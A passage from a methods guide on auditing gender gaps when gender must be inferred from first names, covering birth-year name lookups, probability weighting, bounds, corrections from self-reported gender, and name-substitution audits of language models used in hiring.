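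Suppose women's true share rose from 4% in 1970 to 20% in 2019. With average scores of 95% at the start and 90% at the end, the measured share would rise from 8.6% to 26%. Parity would look closer than it was, because growth would appear slightly faster and women would appear to be 19 points short of the 45% mark instead of 25. This agrees with Wang and colleagues' view that a more precise method would probably give a more pessimistic forecast. Names that changed gender have the opposite effect, because they inflate the early shares most and so hide some of the growth.

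Misa's forecast for software engineering sounds much more hopeful, but its dates don't match the growth rates in the study. Misa expects rough parity by 2040 if women's share grows as it did from 1976 to 2010, or by 2070 if it grows at the slower pace of 1995 to 2010. Those rates are 3.9 and 2.2 percentage points per decade. Starting from 25% in 2010, women would reach only about 37% by 2040 at the faster rate and 38% by 2070 at the slower one. They would pass 45% around 2061 and 2101, respectively.

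In the ACM groups, women's share of authors rose by 4.9 percentage points between 1980 and 2000. At that pace it would reach 45% in about 2113, close to Wang and colleagues' 2124. Including the rapid growth of the 1970s makes the date earlier, about 2061. The choice of decades therefore changes the forecast by about 50 years, even when every name's gender comes from a table for the right period.

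## Looking names up by year of birth

An auditor can avoid much of the Leslie problem by looking up each name in records from around the person's year of birth. The R package `gender`, which Blevins and Mullen introduced in *Jane, John … Leslie?*, does this with dated records such as the Social Security counts. The user enters a first name and a year of birth, or a range of years, and the package returns the shares of girls and boys among babies given that name in those years, with a label for the larger share.

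*Predicting Gender Using Historical Data* (Mullen, 2021), the package's guide, uses Madison and Hillary as examples. In the package's output, both names are entirely male for births in 1940. For births in 2000, Hillary is entirely female and Madison is 99.3% female.

### From an exact year to a guessed one

What the package does depends on how much the user knows about the person's age:

1. With an exact birth year, it reads one row of the table. For Sidney in 1935, this gives a p(F) of 8.7%.
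2. With a range of years, it adds up the girls and the boys across the range before dividing. For the 1930s there were 697 girls and 9,413 boys named Sidney, so p(F) is 697 / 10,110, or 6.9%.
3. With only some other date, the user first has to turn that date into a range of birth years by assuming how old the person was. Blevins and Mullen suggest 18 to 24 for the editors of a college newspaper. Someone who edited the paper in 1990 was therefore probably born between 1966 and 1972.

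They illustrate the difference with six invented editors who share the names Madison, Morgan and Jan. A user who ignored dates might label all six female, but judging by their birth years, four were probably men.

For Sidney, a small error in the birth year hardly matters, because the name's p(F) stayed between 4.3% and 9.2% throughout the 1930s.

A wide range of birth years can mislead in the same way as a table that pools all years, because the years when a name was popular count for more. Madison became popular for girls after 1985, so a range from 1970 to 1995 would make the name look female even for someone who was probably born in the 1970s. A narrow range is much safer for a name like this.

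An auditor can set a separate range of birth years for each person in a dataset, using exact years for some people and guesses for others. The guide lists Social Security data for births up to 2012, which is recent enough for almost anyone applying for a job in 2026.

### How old to assume people were

Blevins and Mullen applied the method to about 80,000 history dissertations completed in the United States between 1950 and 2012. They assumed that historians finish a dissertation between the ages of 25 and 45, so for a dissertation from 1995 they used births from 1950 to 1970.

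Misa instead uses a single year, 30 years before each author's paper appeared. An author called Jamie who published in 2010 is assigned a p(F) of 0.802, because parents gave the name to 11,526 girls and 2,846 boys in 1980.

Misa's choice has better evidence behind it than Blevins and Mullen's age range, which is only a reasonable assumption. Misa had identified the gender of many authors individually and found that a 30-year shift gave the most accurate results. But those authors were computer scientists. Historians often publish later in life, so the best shift for them may be longer, and there is no reason to expect 30 years to suit job applicants or people taking out car loans.

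A rule that works well on average can still fail for an individual. Leslie Lamport was born in 1941, when 24% of babies named Leslie were girls. For a paper that Lamport published in 1980, the 30-year rule estimates a birth year of 1950, when 52% of babies named Leslie were girls. An auditor with a 50% threshold would label Lamport female because the estimated birth year was nine years too late.

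Leslie's p(F) was changing unusually fast in those years, by about three percentage points a year. Between 1950 and 2000 it rose by less than one point a year on average. A five-year error in someone's age therefore matters mainly for names that are changing rapidly.

When people's ages vary widely, the range of birth years has to be wide too. *Dialog Structure Through the Lens of Gender, Gender Environment, and Power* (2017) labelled people who sent and received emails at the energy company Enron between 1998 and 2001. The researchers assumed that employees of a large company were between 24 and 67, so they used births from 1931 to 1977. They accepted a name only if at least 95% of its bearers in those years had the same sex, and about 93% of the names in the file met this rule. The 47-year range leaves out everyone born after 1977, including nearly all the girls named Madison, but it can't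 separate an older male Leslie from a younger female one, and both would go unlabelled under the 95% rule.

### Graduation years on résumés

Employers seldom ask applicants for a date of birth, but many résumés give a graduation year. Most Americans who go straight from school to college finish a bachelor's degree at about 22, so an auditor can subtract 22 from the graduation year to estimate the birth year, then look up the name for that year and a few years on either side.

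Suppose a firm has two applicants called Jan, one who graduated in 1987 and was probably born around 1965, and one who graduated in 2020 and was probably born around 1998. In US records, 82% of Jans born in 1965 were female, compared with only 14% of those born in 1998. An auditor who looks the name up by year of birth would therefore label the first applicant female and the second male, while one using a table without dates would give both the same label.

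Estimating birth year from college graduation fails for people who went to college later in life. If an applicant graduated at 35 and the auditor assumes 22, the auditor will look up births 13 years too late. Because American names have on balance shifted towards girls, the auditor will then mislabel men as female more often than women as male. High school graduation year is a better guide because people finish high school at more similar ages. If the résumé lists jobs from before the degree, the auditor should estimate birth year from the earliest date.

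Some applicants leave out their graduation year, and older ones may do so more often because they worry about age discrimination. An auditor who dropped everyone without a graduation year could lose many older applicants, whose names a modern table is most likely to get wrong. It is better to keep everyone who left out the year and assign each of them a wide range of possible birth years.

An employer can check its assumptions on its own staff, since it usually has their dates of birth and often their sex. It can guess each employee's birth year from the résumé, label the name, and check how often each is right. It can then try other assumed ages, much as Misa tried different shifts on authors whose gender was already known.

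### When only the ages of the group are known

Sometimes an auditor knows the mix of ages in a group but not the age of any one person. For example, a lender might remove dates of birth from its loan files to protect privacy but report how many borrowers were born in each decade. The auditor can then average p(F) over the likely birth years.

Let w be the share of the group born in a given year, r the share of all babies born that year who received the name, and p the name's p(F) for that year. The average is:

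p(F) for the group = sum of (w × r × p) / sum of (w × r)

The formula includes r because a name may have been more common in some years than in others. If the name was equally common in every year, r cancels out and the formula becomes an ordinary weighted average.

Suppose the lender finances cars in a university town and a retirement town. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume all the borrowers were born around 1941, 1950 or 2000, and the name Leslie was equally common in all three years.

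| Born around | p(F) for Leslie | Share of borrowers, university town | Share of borrowers, retirement town |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1941 | 24% | 0% | 40% |
| 1950 | 52% | 10% | 50% |
| 2000 | 96% | 90% | 10% |
| Average p(F) | | 92% | 45% |

With a 50% threshold, the auditor would label every Leslie in the university town female and every Leslie in the retirement town male. If Leslie had been twice as common in the two earlier years as in 2000, the averages would be 88% and 43%, and the labels would stay the same.

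In the retirement town, the group average improves the labels only a little. According to Misa, NamSor, which ignores dates, gives Leslie a p(F) of 87%. An auditor using it would label every Leslie female and get 55 out of 100 wrong. With the group average, the auditor would get 45 wrong. With each person's exact birth year, the auditor would still get 34 wrong, mainly because parents in 1950 gave the name to girls and boys about equally often. In the university town, all three methods label every Leslie female and get about eight out of 100 wrong.

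The average also gives every Leslie in a town the same p(F), although the older ones are more likely to be men. If older borrowers pay different interest rates from younger ones, part of that difference can still appear as a false gender gap. Individual birth years reduce this problem because the auditor can give older and younger Leslies different values of p(F).

### What a birth year cannot fix

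A birth year helps only if the person's parents followed American naming habits. A man named Jan born in Poland in 1965 will look female in US records, and the auditor will be fairly confident in the wrong label. The R package has dated records for Canada and five European countries, but they end in 1910, so they are no use for people alive today.

Many foreign names are missing from US records. Misa found that more than 40% of authors' names at the software engineering conferences held in Japan in 1982 and 1999 were not in the Social Security file. The R package also labelled very few of the Chinese names that Pipal and colleagues tested, and only 56.5% of those labels matched the gender of most people with the name, which is little better than chance.

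A birth year also doesn't account for how many women work in a field. Misa checked all 133 people called Leslie who published in the ACM's digital library between 1970 and 2020. All those who published from 1972 to 1979 were men, and the numbers of women and men among the Leslies became roughly equal only around 2005. The 30-year rule assumes that a Leslie who published in 1980 was born in 1950, which gives a p(F) of 52%. But only 12.4% of authors in Misa's study of the ACM's interest groups were women that year, and in a field with so few women, a Leslie born in 1950 had only about a 13% chance of being a woman.

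For groups of fewer than about 100 people, Misa recommends researching everyone individually. For groups of up to about 500, Misa suggests combining individual research with dated lookups, and for more than 1,000, drawing a random sample first. An auditor can often save work by checking only the people with mixed or shifting names. If 5% of 1,000 applicants have such names, an employer could ask those 50 people their gender.

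### Is the extra information worth having?

Van Buskirk, Clauset and Larremore concluded in *An Open-Source Cultural Consensus Approach to Name-Based Gender Classification* (2023) that further information about a person, such as cultural background, is unlikely to improve gender labels based on names much. Their classifier combines 36 public sources of names from more than 150 countries and gives more weight to sources that usually agree with the others. It matched the recorded gender of about 96% of the people it labelled, roughly as well as the commercial services.

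They tested this conclusion using country rather than birth year. They had no record of where people came from, so they used software to guess each person's ethnicity from their first and last name, and from that a likely country. They then relabelled the names using data for that country only. Accuracy did not change significantly in two of their three test datasets and fell in the third. The new method changed only 12% of the labels, so it had little chance to improve accuracy.

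A recorded birth year gives the auditor information that the name does not. A country guessed by software adds less, because the guess is based only on the name. Knowing the actual country can also help somewhat. Pipal and colleagues found that setting Genderize.io to use Chinese data raised its accuracy on Chinese names by 3.3 percentage points, although the share of names it could label fell from 79% to 50%.

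Van Buskirk and colleagues counted a name as clear if at least 90% of its bearers had the same gender. They sorted the remaining names by whether knowing the country or the decade made them clear. In each test dataset, 97% or 98% of the names that became clear went into the country group, leaving roughly one person in 500 with a name in the decade group.

That figure understates how much a birth year could help, for three reasons:

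- If either the country or the decade would make a name clear, the researchers put it in the country group.
- To decide whether the decade helps, they averaged a name's uncertainty over all decades. A name can fail this test if it was mixed for a long time, even if it was clear before and afterwards. This is probably why they classed Leslie as weakly gendered, with an expected error rate of 42%. For an American Leslie born in 2000, the error rate is 4%.
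- Names such as Ashley and Madison can look clearly female when all years are pooled, so the method would not identify them as names for which the decade matters.

The researchers did not use anyone's birth year, so we cannot tell from their results whether doing so would have helped. The test datasets could have shown some effect of birth year, since one came from a survey of 7,188 American academics, who must have ranged from young lecturers to professors near retirement.

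They are probably right that the effect on overall accuracy would be small. Among the surveyed academics, 5.2% had names whose gender depends on country or decade, and the classifier got 78% of them right. Another 4.0% had weakly gendered names, and it got 70% of those right. These errors affect about 2.3% of the academics, so even perfect information about these names could not raise accuracy by more than about 2.3 points. Clearly gendered names add less than one point of error.

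Blevins and Mullen offer little direct proof for their claim that their method is more accurate. When they estimated the errors in the Kantrowitz lists, they assumed that their own labels were better. On that assumption, the lists gave the wrong gender for about 3% of names and marked as ambiguous another 4.7% that a dated lookup could have settled. Misa's comparison with authors identified by hand is stronger evidence that dates help, at least for historical groups.

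Overall accuracy is the wrong way to judge a lookup by birth year in an audit, because the lookup mainly corrects the labels of older men, and errors among them can create a false gender gap or inflate a small count of women. A lender with millions of borrowers of all ages should use birth years, since it usually has them already and the lookup takes almost no extra work, but an employer whose applicants are all recent graduates can ignore them.

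### Language models given a birth year

An auditor might also give a language model the name and birth year and ask for the gender. You, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Binary Gender Labels*, tested this on names from the United States, Canada and France. They used a third category, neutral, and labelled each name separately for each year:

- neutral if at least 10% of the babies with the name were girls and at least 10% were boys
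- female if at least 85% were girls
- male if at least 85% were boys

The rules overlap slightly, because a name that is 87% female fits the first two. The same name can also have different labels in different years. Victory, for example, was labeled male in 1933, female in 2000 and neutral in 2016.

You and colleagues then made a harder test from names whose label had changed. The American version had 3,996 entries, each a name in a particular year, and 58% of them were neutral. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 labeled 55.6% of the entries correctly without a birth year, but only 41.9% with one. The other four models also did worse with the year, and You and colleagues concluded that birth years do not improve accuracy, especially for names that have changed gender.

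When given the year of birth, GPT-3.5 did better on names that were clearly male or female in that year. This improvement isn't visible in the overall figures because the model did much worse on neutral names, recognizing only 3.9% of them instead of 31.8%. The table separates the clear names from the total, using the published results for each category.

| Model | All names, without year | All names, with year | Clear names, without year | Clear names, with year |
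|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 55.6% | 41.9% | 88.6% | 94.6% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 52.7% | 45.8% | 89.9% | 94.6% |
| Llama 3 | 45.8% | 41.1% | 92.8% | 95.2% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 54.2% | 51.9% | 84.8% | 78.7% |
| Llama 2 | 63.9% | 61.0% | 22.0% | 53.2% |

On clear names, adding the birth year cut GPT-3.5's error rate by about half, and only Mixtral got worse. The models may have improved without using information about how the names had changed, because a model that answers "neutral" less often will do better on clear names and worse on neutral ones, whether or not it uses the year sensibly. The improvement also depended on the prompt. When the prompt included five worked examples, GPT-3.5 did much worse on clear names with the year than without it.

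Many of the errors on neutral names come from how "neutral" was defined. The prompt without examples told the models to answer "neutral" if a name was not predominantly associated with one gender, but did not mention the 10% cutoff. If 80% of the babies with a name were boys, most people would call it predominantly male, but a model that answered "male" got no credit.

BERT, an older type of language model, had the advantage of training on names that the researchers had labelled with these cutoffs. On a general test with equal numbers of male, female and neutral names, its accuracy on American names rose from 88.1% to 89.6% when it also had the birth year. Adding the birth year made no difference for French names, and accuracy on Canadian names fell very slightly. You et al. did not report BERT's results on the harder test, so we can infer little from the small gain about names that have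 changed gender.

These models are several generations old, and newer studies have not repeated the test. In November 2026, Pipal and colleagues gave newer models each person's name and country but no birth year. *Gendered Cultural Discourse in Japan across the Prewar-Postwar Transition* (2025) used GPT-4o mini to label Japanese writers from different decades. The model correctly labeled about 94% of names on general lists of Japanese names, but the researchers could not check its labels for the writers because most were too obscure.

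Some evidence suggests that even small models associate names with a generation. In *Name-Bias in Large Language Models*, Bhetwal, Mert and Whitehouse (2026) asked five small models which of two names fitted a sentence better, using names popular in the 1980s or the 2010s. Four of the five tended to choose the 1980s names when other differences were held constant. The researchers did not ask the models to infer anyone's gender, so the study doesn't show whether the models have learned that a name's gender has changed.

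An auditor has little reason to use a language model for names in the Social Security file. You et al. calculated the correct answers for their American test from that file, so looking up each name by birth year would have got every one right. A language model is more useful for names that the tables lack. In a test by Pipal et al., Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled about a quarter of the Chinese names that Genderize.io could not, and 87.7% of those labels matched the majority gender. An auditor can therefore look up every name by birth year first and send only the missing ones to a model.

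## Estimating the gap when gender stays uncertain

Looking names up by year of birth still leaves some people's gender uncertain, because parents give names such as Riley to girls and boys in the same year. An auditor can estimate the gap without determining each person's gender, but each method requires an assumption about the people with these names. The auditor can't test that assumption from the outcomes alone.

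### Thresholds and weights

Suppose a program screens 1,000 applicants, and an auditor has looked up each applicant's name by year of birth. 900 applicants have names used by only one gender. The other 100 have names with a p(F) of 0.6, so about 60 of them are women.

| Names | Applicants | Women among them | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women's names | 450 | 450 | 135 (30%) |
| Mixed names | 100 | 60 | 34 (34%) |
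| Men's names | 450 | 0 | 180 (40%) |

With a 50% threshold, the auditor labels everyone with a mixed name female and measures a gap of −9.3 percentage points (30.7% against 40%). With a 95% threshold, the auditor drops the mixed names and measures a gap of −10 points.

The alternative is to weight each person by p(F):

- Women's rate = sum of (p(F) × outcome) / sum of p(F)
- Men's rate = sum of ((1 − p(F)) × outcome) / sum of (1 − p(F))

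Each applicant with a mixed name counts as 0.6 of a woman and 0.4 of a man. Women's rate is then 155.4 out of 510 (30.5%) and men's is 193.6 out of 490 (39.5%), a gap of −9.0 percentage points.

The correct figure depends on how the program treats people with mixed names, which the table cannot show. If it passes 30% of women and 40% of men regardless of name, then 18 of the 60 women and 16 of the 40 men with mixed names passed, and the true gap is −10. If its decisions depend only on the name, women and men with mixed names both passed at 34%, and the true gap is −9.0.

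### When the weighted estimate is wrong

Chen and colleagues proposed the weighted estimate and worked out its error. It is wrong to the extent that gender and outcome are still related among people who share a name. For a gap between women and men, their result comes to this:

error in the gap = − average of [p(F) × (1 − p(F)) × d] / [P × (1 − P)]

Here d is the difference in outcome between women and men with the same name, P is the share of women among all applicants, and the average is taken over all applicants. If the pass rate for women with mixed names is 10 points lower than for men with mixed names, the error in the example is about +1 point, which changes the gap from −10 to −9.0. If the two groups pass equally often, d and the error are both zero.

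Names that are nearly all one gender add little to the error, because p(F) × (1 − p(F)) is 0.25 for an evenly mixed name but under 0.01 for one that is 99% female. But weighting can be less accurate than labelling. If half the applicants had names with a p(F) of 0.95, half had names with a p(F) of 0.05, and the outcome depended on gender alone, a true gap of 10 points would appear as 9 points when labelling with a 50% threshold and 8.1 when weighting.

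Chen and colleagues' invented lenders show both possibilities. For the lender described earlier, which decided by neighborhood alone, weighting gives the true gap of 40 points, while thresholds give 100. For another lender, which favors the disadvantaged race within each neighborhood, the true gap is 10 points, but thresholds give 46 and weighting gives about 18. In their real mortgage data, thresholds exaggerated the racial gaps and weighting understated them.

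Weighting suits a decision-maker who learns an applicant's gender only from the name. McCartan and colleagues give the example of a manager who reviews applications on paper, but the estimate of group membership must use everything the manager saw. This condition is hard to meet in hiring. A résumé may also show a career break, and if women called Riley have more of these than men called Riley, a program that penalizes breaks will treat the two groups differently. No name table shows how p(F) varies with career breaks, so the weighted estimate will probably understate the gap.

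Weighting can fail badly when the available information barely predicts the group. *Coarsening Latent-Class Probabilities* (2026) estimated racial disparities among 30,162 people in a census dataset, using traits such as occupation and family relationship to predict race. For the combination of racial groups that the method could distinguish least well, the weighted estimate was −0.584, compared with −0.079 from recorded race. First names predict gender far better than occupation predicts race, so a gender audit should rarely have an error this large.

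### Why an outdated table still causes errors

Chen and colleagues' result assumes that the probabilities are correct for the people in the audit. An outdated table breaks this assumption. If it gives Leslie a p(F) of 0.96, the weighted estimate counts 100 Leslies born in 1941 as 96 women, although only about 24 of them are. Most of the results these Leslies add to the women's average therefore come from men.

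A p(F) that is right on average can also produce a false gap if it ignores age. In the earlier example, 40% of the firm's younger applicants and 20% of its older ones pass regardless of gender, and 50 older men and 50 younger women are called Leslie. A p(F) of 0.5 is right for the Leslies as a group, but weighting each of them by 0.5 gives a pass rate of 29.75% for women and 30.25% for men, a false gap of half a percentage point.

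The error occurs because the female Leslies are young and the male ones are old, so among people called Leslie, gender and outcome are related through age. Using birth year along with the name removes the error. The older Leslies then get a p(F) of 0, the younger ones get 1, and the estimated gap is zero.

McCartan and colleagues advise analysts to care more about calibration than accuracy. Probabilities are calibrated if, for example, 80% of the people with a p(F) of 0.8 are women. In their tests on North Carolina voters, using more precise addresses raised the accuracy of inferred race from 76.2% to 79.6% but barely improved the estimated disparities. For gender, an auditor should therefore worry less about how many names are mixed than about whether p(F) is right for each age group. McCartan and colleagues also recommend setting the overall share of each group to match the people under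 study, and checking the results against a small survey.

### Correcting with self-reported gender

If some people in the dataset have reported their own gender, the auditor can measure the labelling errors and reverse them. As in the earlier formula for the measured share of women, s is the share of women labelled correctly and e is the share of men labelled female. Solving that formula for the true share gives:

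true share = (measured share − e) / (s − e)

In the profession where women appeared to be 8.55% of members, s was 0.95 and e was 0.04. The corrected share is (0.0855 − 0.04) / (0.95 − 0.04), or 5%, which is the true share. *Measuring Fairness Under Unawareness of Sensitive Attributes* (2021) uses a similar approach to group gaps, called "quantification", which estimates how common a group is instead of trying to label each member correctly.

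The correction works only if s and e describe the people in the audit. Suppose the auditor measured them among younger members, few of whom are men with names that later became female, and found an e of 0.01. The corrected share would be 8.0%, hardly better than the original 8.55%.

The opposite mistake, applying the older group's e to a younger profession, is worse. In a younger profession with 5% women and an e of 0.01, the measured share of women would be 5.7%. Correcting this with an e of 0.04 would lower it to 1.9%, much further from the truth than the uncorrected figure. If the measured share is smaller than e, the corrected share is negative, a clear sign that the error rates come from the wrong population.

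Error rates also differ between groups of the same age. *Inferring Mobility of Care Travel Behavior From Transit Origin-Destination Data* found average accuracy of 87% for Black and Asian riders, compared with 94% overall. An auditor should therefore draw the sample from the same applicants, and measure s and e separately for each age group if there are enough replies.

A small sample may not estimate e precisely enough. With a sample of 400 men and a true value of 0.04, the estimate could easily fall anywhere between 0.02 and 0.06, which puts the corrected share between about 3% and 7%. Asking 400 randomly chosen members their gender would give the share of women directly, with about the same margin of error.

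Checking some people with each label is more efficient. If the auditor checks 200 members labelled female and 200 labelled male, they can estimate the fraction of women in each group and add up the results. This gives a margin of error of roughly one point instead of two.

Topaz and Sen did something similar for journal editors. An expert checked 30 positions that Genderize.io had labelled female and 30 it had labelled male, and confirmed 25 of the female labels and all of the male ones. Topaz and Sen therefore gave each of the 783 unchecked positions labelled female an 83.3% chance of being held by a woman. With only 30 checks, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 66% to 93%, which would put women in about 520 to 730 of those positions. Manual checks also leave some people unclassified, as with 41 of the 300 scientists Kwiek had checked by hand.

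For a gap in outcomes, the auditor can apply the share formula separately to the people who passed and those who didn't. Suppose 120 of 400 women and 240 of 600 men pass, with the same s of 0.95 and e of 0.04:

| Applicants | Number | Labelled female | Corrected share of women | Women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passed | 360 | 34.3% | 33.3% | 120 |
| Rejected | 640 | 43.8% | 43.75% | 280 |

The corrected pass rates are 30% for women and 40% for men, so the corrected gap is −10 points, compared with a measured gap of −9.1. Dividing the measured gap by a + b − 1, as described earlier, gives the same answer if a and b come from these applicants.

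Both corrections assume that labelling errors are unrelated to the outcome. With the share formula, the auditor can drop this assumption by measuring s and e separately for applicants who passed and those who were rejected. This requires a larger sample, and rejected applicants may be less willing to reply.

### Reporting a range

Without self-reports, an auditor can calculate the smallest and largest gaps that fit the data. Kallus, Mao and Zhou (2019), in *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination*, consider an auditor who has two datasets, one with names and outcomes but not gender, and the other with names and gender but not outcomes. They prove that the datasets generally can't determine the exact gap, however large they are, unless the name perfectly predicts either gender or the outcome.

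In the example with 1,000 applicants, 34 people with mixed names passed, but the auditor doesn't know how many of them were women. If all 34 were women, women's pass rate was 33.1% and men's was 36.7%, a gap of −3.6 points. If all 34 were men, the rates were 26.5% and 43.7%, a gap of −17.2 points. The true gap must be between these two values.

The general rule for each name is simple:

- The number of women who passed can't exceed the number of women with the name or the number of people with the name who passed, whichever is smaller.
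- It can't be less than the number who passed minus the number of men with the name, or less than zero.

If the auditor assumes that women with mixed names did no better than men with mixed names, the range for the gap narrows to between −17.2 and −9.0. The weighted estimate is then the smallest gap that fits the data, so it is a useful cautious figure when there is good reason to expect bias against women.

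The method also applies to gender, and the calculation is simplest with two groups. First names should also give narrower bounds than the information Kallus and colleagues used for race. They tested the method on 14,903 mortgage applications, predicting race from county and income. The bounds always contained the true gap, but they were so wide that they also included zero. The bounds were much narrower for a program that recommended doses of the blood thinner warfarin, where genetic data predicted race well. For Asian patients, those bounds excluded zero.

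Even first names may not indicate gender accurately enough to confirm a small gap. In the example, if 2% of people with each "women's" or "men's" name were of the other gender, the bounds would widen to −20.8 and 0 points. The auditor could no longer rule out equal treatment, although the most likely gap would still be about 10 points.

The bounds also depend on the accuracy of the table. Kallus and colleagues require that each group make up the same share of people with a given name in both datasets. In the firm with two age groups, a table that listed Leslie as entirely female would give a single figure of −0.5 instead of a range, although the true gap is zero. An auditor who is unsure of p(F) should calculate the bounds with several plausible values and report the widest range. *Beyond Internal Data* (2025) offers a related method for separate datasets that are inconsistent with each other.

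### Comparing outcomes across names

McCartan and colleagues developed a method for race that makes almost the opposite assumption to weighting. Weighting assumes that gender makes no difference among people with the same name. Applied to gender, their method would assume that the name makes no difference among people of the same gender. The pass rate for each name is then a mixture of two unknown rates:

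pass rate for a name = p(F) × women's rate + (1 − p(F)) × men's rate

Any two names with different values of p(F) are enough to solve for both rates, and more names make the estimates more precise. In the example, the rate is 30% for the women's names and 40% for the men's names, so the estimated gap is −10 percentage points. The formula predicts 34% for the mixed names, which is what the auditor observed.

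Their full method, BIRDiE, starts from race probabilities based on surname and address. It assumes that surnames are unrelated to the outcome among people who match on race, area and any other recorded traits. For the North Carolina voters, the actual gap in Democratic registration was 54.6 points. Weighting estimated it at only 24.1 points, labelling by the most likely race at 32.5, and BIRDiE at 48.5.

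The idea applies less well to gender than the bounds do. Surnames rarely indicate gender in the United States, so an auditor would have to use first names, which McCartan and colleagues warn may be more closely related to social class because parents choose them. First names are also related to age. Women called Dorothy are older on average than women called Madison, so their outcomes may differ for reasons unrelated to gender. Comparing people of the same age removes that problem but not the one with class. The assumption also fails if recruiters react to the names themselves.

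An auditor can partly test the assumption by comparing pass rates among applicants of the same age whose names are nearly always female. If the rates clearly differ from name to name, the method is unsafe. McCartan and colleagues ran a similar test with groups of surnames and found relationships too small to change their results much.

*Gendered Misclassification from Surname-Based Race Imputation* found a larger problem in BIRDiE when women had taken a husband's surname. The method overstated Democratic registration by 7.5 points among Asian women and 3.4 points among Asian men. It therefore estimated a gap of 9.4 points between Asian women and men, compared with 5.2 points using self-reported race. First names seldom change at marriage, but the same kind of error could arise with any name that is more informative about some people than others.

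*Any Old Tom, Dick or Harry* (2025) avoids some of these assumptions by studying names instead of people. It scores each first name by how male it is and compares how often papers by people with each name are cited. It treats the results as reliable evidence about women and men only for names that are almost entirely one gender. This method would suit an auditor who wants to know whether feminine names do worse, but not one who needs to measure the gap between women and men.

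### Checks for a record audit

Several methods can give similar estimates that are all wrong. The table shows the firm with 50 older men and 50 younger women, all called Leslie, where the true gap is zero.

| How the auditor treats Leslie | Gap among all applicants | Gap within each age group |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled female, from a table of recent births | −0.5 | 0 |
| Labelled male, from a table of early births | −0.5 | 0 |
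| Dropped as ambiguous | −0.5 | 0 |
| Weighted by a p(F) of 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Looked up by year of birth | 0 | 0 |

Calculating the gap by age band is the most useful check, because it exposes the false gap however the auditor treats the name Leslie. The auditor calculates the gap separately for applicants under 35, from 35 to 50, and over 50, for example, then averages the three results, weighted by group size. If this average differs from the overall gap, the labels may be wrong, or the women who apply may really be younger than the men. Looking names up by birth year can help tell these explanations apart. A real gap within a band may still look too small, because age bands don't undo shrinkage.

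The auditor can repeat the analysis with a table of births from 1950 to 1970 and another from 1985 to 2005. Both runs use the same applicants and outcomes, so any change in the gap comes from the labels, not from chance. The auditor should also count the people whose label changes. In the example, the gap is −0.5 with either table, but all 100 Leslies switch from one gender to the other. If only a few dozen people switch, the auditor can look them up or ask them.

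If the program's output varies from run to run, the auditor should first run it twice with the same labels. *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025) similarly argues that without a baseline, readers can't tell the effect of missing labels from this ordinary variation.

The auditor recalculates the gap without names that shift gender, removing every name whose p(F) differs substantially between the two tables, for example by 0.2 or more. This removes names such as Madison that look clearly female in a pooled table. It works best within age bands, because dropping names can itself create a false gap. If removing only 2% of a band's applicants changes its gap a lot, those applicants need a closer look.

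Kwiek's threshold of 0.90 left 25% of scientists without a gender label, and raising it to 0.99 left 38% unlabelled. *Performance of name-to-gender inference*, a comparison of three commercial tools, found that thresholds reduced errors among the names that still got a label but disproportionately excluded people from Asian countries.

The auditor should report the unlabelled share for each age band and compare the pass rates of labelled and unlabelled applicants, which doesn't require knowing anyone's gender. *A gender equality paradox in academic publishing* corrected for missing labels by scaling up the counts of women and men separately in each country. The scaling factors were high for China and Taiwan because many common Chinese names become ambiguous when written in Latin letters. This method can correct a count of women, but not a gap in pass rates if unlabelled women passed at a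 different rate from labelled women. If 36% of labelled applicants pass but only 20% of unlabelled ones do, the auditor needs to find out who the unlabelled applicants are before relying on the gender gap among the labelled ones.

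## Audits that put names into prompts and résumés

A name-substitution audit involves no real applicants, but its result can still be wrong if the system associates a name with a different gender than the auditor does, or if the name suggests an age as well as a gender.

The method comes from experiments on employers. For *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent out otherwise identical résumés under different names, and employers called back more of the applicants with White-sounding names. An audit of a language model follows much the same steps:

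1. Collect some résumés and remove the names, pronouns and anything else that indicates gender.
2. Choose a list of women's names and a list of men's names.
3. Put every name on every résumé and leave the rest of the text unchanged.
4. Ask the model the same question about each version, such as whether to hire the applicant, in a separate conversation each time.
5. Compare the average answers for the two lists, and check whether the difference exceeds the model's ordinary variation from run to run.

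Every résumé appears under every name, so differences in qualifications can't explain a gap in approval rates. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026), GPT-3.5 Turbo approved men 1.92 percentage points more often than women. It approved only the man in 1,750 pairs and only the woman in 827. These figures imply about 48,000 pairs in total, so the model made the same decision for both candidates in roughly 95% of them. GPT-3.5 Turbo was the only one of 13 models to favor men. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5.4 mini showed no gap, and Claude 3 Haiku had the largest gap in favor of women, at 5.8 points.

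### How a name can mislead the audit

If a model treats some of the women's names as men's, the measured gap shrinks. The shrinkage formula for record audits applies here too, with a and b now the shares of the women's and men's lists that the model treats as the intended gender. If a model favors women by 5 points but treats two of the 25 women's names as male, the auditor will measure a gap of 4.6 points.

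Auditors can distort their results by accepting names that are only weakly linked to one gender. *Bias in the Tails* (2026), an audit of hiring with language models, used 320 first names and labeled each with its majority gender in Social Security data. Under that rule, a name that is 51% female counts as a woman's name, though a model may associate it almost as strongly with men.

A difference in age between the lists can do more harm, because it can create a gap or reverse one. If the model responds to the age that a name suggests, then:

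measured gap = gender gap + (effect of one year of age × difference in suggested age)

Suppose a model ignores gender but scores applicants 0.3 points higher for each year of apparent age. If the men's names suggest people four years older than the women's names do, women will score 1.2 points lower, and the auditor will report a bias against women that the model doesn't have.

### Gendered names compared with stated pronouns

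Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026), in *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, tested two ways of indicating gender on the same 120 real, anonymized résumés. They told each model that it was a hiring manager and asked, in separate questions, how qualified the candidate was on a scale from 1 to 10, whether to hire the candidate, and how much to pay.

In one version, each applicant had one of the 25 most popular girls' names or one of the 25 most popular boys' names of the 2000s, such as Emily or Jacob. In the other, each had one of 25 gender-neutral names, such as Jordan or Casey, followed by "(she/her)", "(he/him)" or "(they/them)".

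Overall, the models were 14.46% more likely to hire women than men with the same résumé. For example, a model that hired 50% of the men would hire about 57% of the women. The models also tended to rate women as more qualified, but most of them offered women less money. The largest pay gap was in consulting, where one model, Mistral, offered women 89 cents for every dollar it offered men. Averaged over all industries, the gap was under 3 cents.

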